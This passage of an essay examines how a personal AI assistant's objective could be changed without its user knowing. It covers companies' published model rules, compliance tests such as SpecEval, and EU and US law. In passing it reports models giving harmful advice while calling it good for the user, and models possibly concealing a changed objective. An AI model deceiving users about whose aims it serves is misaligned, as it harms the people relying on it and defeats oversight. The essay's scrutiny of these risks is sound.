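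A version without personalisation isn't neutral either. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers were already haphazardly tailoring models to the few workers who rated their output. Five contractors supplied half the data in one project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% in another. Ruth could better detect a change that affects everybody by comparing her assistant with last month's version or another company's.

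Another company's assistant can help Ruth only if she can give it her notes, mail and logs, which is the main argument for separating ownership of the data from ownership of the model. Ruth could rent a model from one company and have another company's model check its log each week for departures from her rules. The reviewer might make mistakes, but her employer would have to compromise both systems to go unnoticed. Storage would still be a problem, because few people want to run their own servers. Branwen also warns that Americans lose legal privacy protection for data they hand to a third party.

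Opting in in March doesn't help Ruth detect what her employer changed in June. Graded intervention doesn't reveal the change either, but it limits the damage. If the assistant may only suggest an early night, she can say no at 7.40. Asking her permission for everything would be no better, since OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that too many trivial requests could get users into the habit of approving them all.

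Regular breaks would show Ruth what she does without the assistant, but not whose objective it serves. They are more useful for preserving her ability to stop using it. The closest evidence comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their well-being improved slightly, and they used Facebook less afterwards than people who had stayed on it. An assistant that pays someone's bills would be harder than Facebook to give up for a month.

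### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Spec on 29 October 2026. One of the revised Spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that rejects both a model that seeks immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. By that standard, an assistant shouldn't have switched off Ruth's internet just because it was 92% sure she would do so herself.

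The revision also sets rules for memory, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. This last rule would forbid the model to write Miriam's parents a letter about a period of doubt when she had asked for one about losing her faith.

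Under the same rules, the model must answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used their personal context. KIberblick recommends testing this by asking the model. An honest answer could reveal a hidden objective, but the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user. A model that has learned a new objective may also describe it as good for the user.

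OpenAI's 2025 rules also forbade its models to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for the company's benefit. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the model should reply that the free one may well be enough. However, the rules let developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, pursue their own aims. In another example, a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's products, and OpenAI treats obeying as correct. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may not know about a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer.

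A developer could therefore change an assistant's objective without Ruth knowing and still comply with the Spec, as long as the change didn't amount to manipulation or break another rule. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers. Goldman made a similar argument about search engines. Yeung's answer applies here too, because customers don't leave over something they can't see. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision leaves this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

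Outsiders can more easily detect changes to the published rules. Within five days of the revision, Mowshowitz compared the two versions and pointed out that OpenAI had demoted its rule on controlling side effects to one that users can override. OpenAI had also removed a section telling the model to love humanity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of making AI something that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing the rules clearly helps people understand AI, but OpenAI still writes them.

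Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets similar limits on influence. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. If it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a warning sign. It shouldn't try to maximise engagement or encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Character may guide a model better in cases nobody foresaw, but outsiders can test a specific rule more easily.

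Researchers have begun to test whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those rules. A program wrote prompts for each statement, and the developer's own model judged whether the replies complied. The researchers found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In one failure, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees although OpenAI wanted it to be "rationally optimistic". These gaps are hard to dismiss because a developer's models should at least satisfy its own judge. But this kind of test measures compliance with published rules, so it could miss an unpublished objective that breaks none of them, or one that affects only certain users.

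### What the law requires

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. In the first, national or international law sets restrictions that nobody can waive. In the second, a provider may add its own restrictions or requirements. In the third, users tailor the assistant within those bounds. For example, a law might forbid secret changes to an assistant's purpose. A provider might decline to offer cut-offs, but if it did offer them, Ruth might choose eight o'clock. Her employer provides her assistant and therefore has more authority over it than she does, so the scheme protects her only if the law makes providers disclose the restrictions and requirements they add.

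The EU's AI Act doesn't go that far. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so a company can break the law without intending to. Since August 2025 regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ruth's unchanged message may well be deceptive, but losing 20 minutes of her evening is unlikely to count as significant harm.

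*The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised a draft of the ban for covering only subliminal techniques, and lawmakers later broadened the ban. The essay also recommended that the Act recognise harm to people's time and autonomy, which the final text doesn't list. That change would bring Ruth's lost evenings closer to being covered by the ban, but it could also cover a lot of ordinary advertising. The essay also proposed requiring informed consent for any experiment that materially alters behaviour, as in medical research. A company would then have to tell Ruth before testing a new objective on her, but not necessarily when it adopted one without a test.

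The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also ban "dark patterns", which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. The newspaper also reports that companies could be fined up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

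The proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The switch would be useful against a companion app that delays users' goodbyes, but it would help Ruth only if she already suspected something was wrong. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well in their dealings with AI agents.

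American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires these chatbots to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires similar reminders for minors and a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules may protect people in danger, but a user can know they are talking to a machine and still not know whose objective it serves.

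A duty of loyalty would address that question directly. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes that companies should not design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them with their data. If the duty covered employers who supply assistants, Ruth would have to show that her employer had put its own interests ahead of hers, for instance on the night her father needed a long call, but she wouldn't have to prove significant harm. The duty wouldn't alert her to the change, but if she became suspicious and sued, a court could order her employer to produce the assistant's instructions.

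Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), criticise an earlier proposal of this kind by the legal scholar Jack Balkin. They doubt that a business funded by targeted advertising can be loyal to its users when its directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. This objection is stronger against an assistant that carries advertising than against one its users pay for. Loyalty also requires a view of the user's best interests. A court would have to decide whether an assistant that finds Neil better odds on Friday is being loyal to him, and that question would be no easier for the court than it was for the designers.

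### Who may overrule the user?

If Neil can edit his assistant's objective at any time, he can delete Tuesday's rule on Friday night. Like Pettit's drinker, he might therefore agree to a 24-hour delay before changes take effect. But if somebody else has taken control of the assistant, the delay gives them another day of influence over him.

A designer could avoid this by separating the assistant from the restriction. Neil could switch off the assistant immediately, so that it no longer advised him or read his messages. His bank would keep blocking payments to bookmakers until 24 hours after he asked it to stop. The delay goes against what Neil wants on Friday, but it is hard to call it paternalistic if he chose its length and nobody else can extend it.

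Ruth could set limits once, and any change outside them would have no effect until she agreed. This would be safer and more effective than asking for her consent to every change. She would soon receive more requests than she could read, and she might ask the assistant to summarise them. If its objective had changed, the system she needed to check would then be describing the change to her. Even with limits, she would need to revisit them as her life changed, and Andriella and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether people's involvement in guiding such systems lasts.

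Under Branwen's principle of mental sovereignty, a provider's constitution and terms of service have no place inside a private assistant, though they may have one in widely used systems. Branwen's position has some merit. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its models to assume, unless they had evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and truth. Few people would object to those values, but a company chose them, and even a slight influence matters when it reaches hundreds of millions of people.

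But *Guardian Angels* has the same problem, because its principle that an assistant should help users develop their ideals is also a choice the assistant's maker made for them. Branwen recommends that the company's founders keep most of the voting power so that commercial pressure can't corrupt it. Users would then depend on the founders' goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense unless attestation, or some other check outside the founders' control, limits what the founders can change.

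Many provider rules restrict what the assistant will help with, and these interfere less with a user's mind than rules that steer her. If the assistant refuses to help Ruth break into her sister's email, she knows and can disagree. But a rule that makes the assistant slightly more encouraging whenever she mentions making peace with her sister may change what she wants, and she would have to read the rule to know. A provider could keep its refusals, which protect other people, while publishing every rule that steers users and letting them turn any of these rules off.
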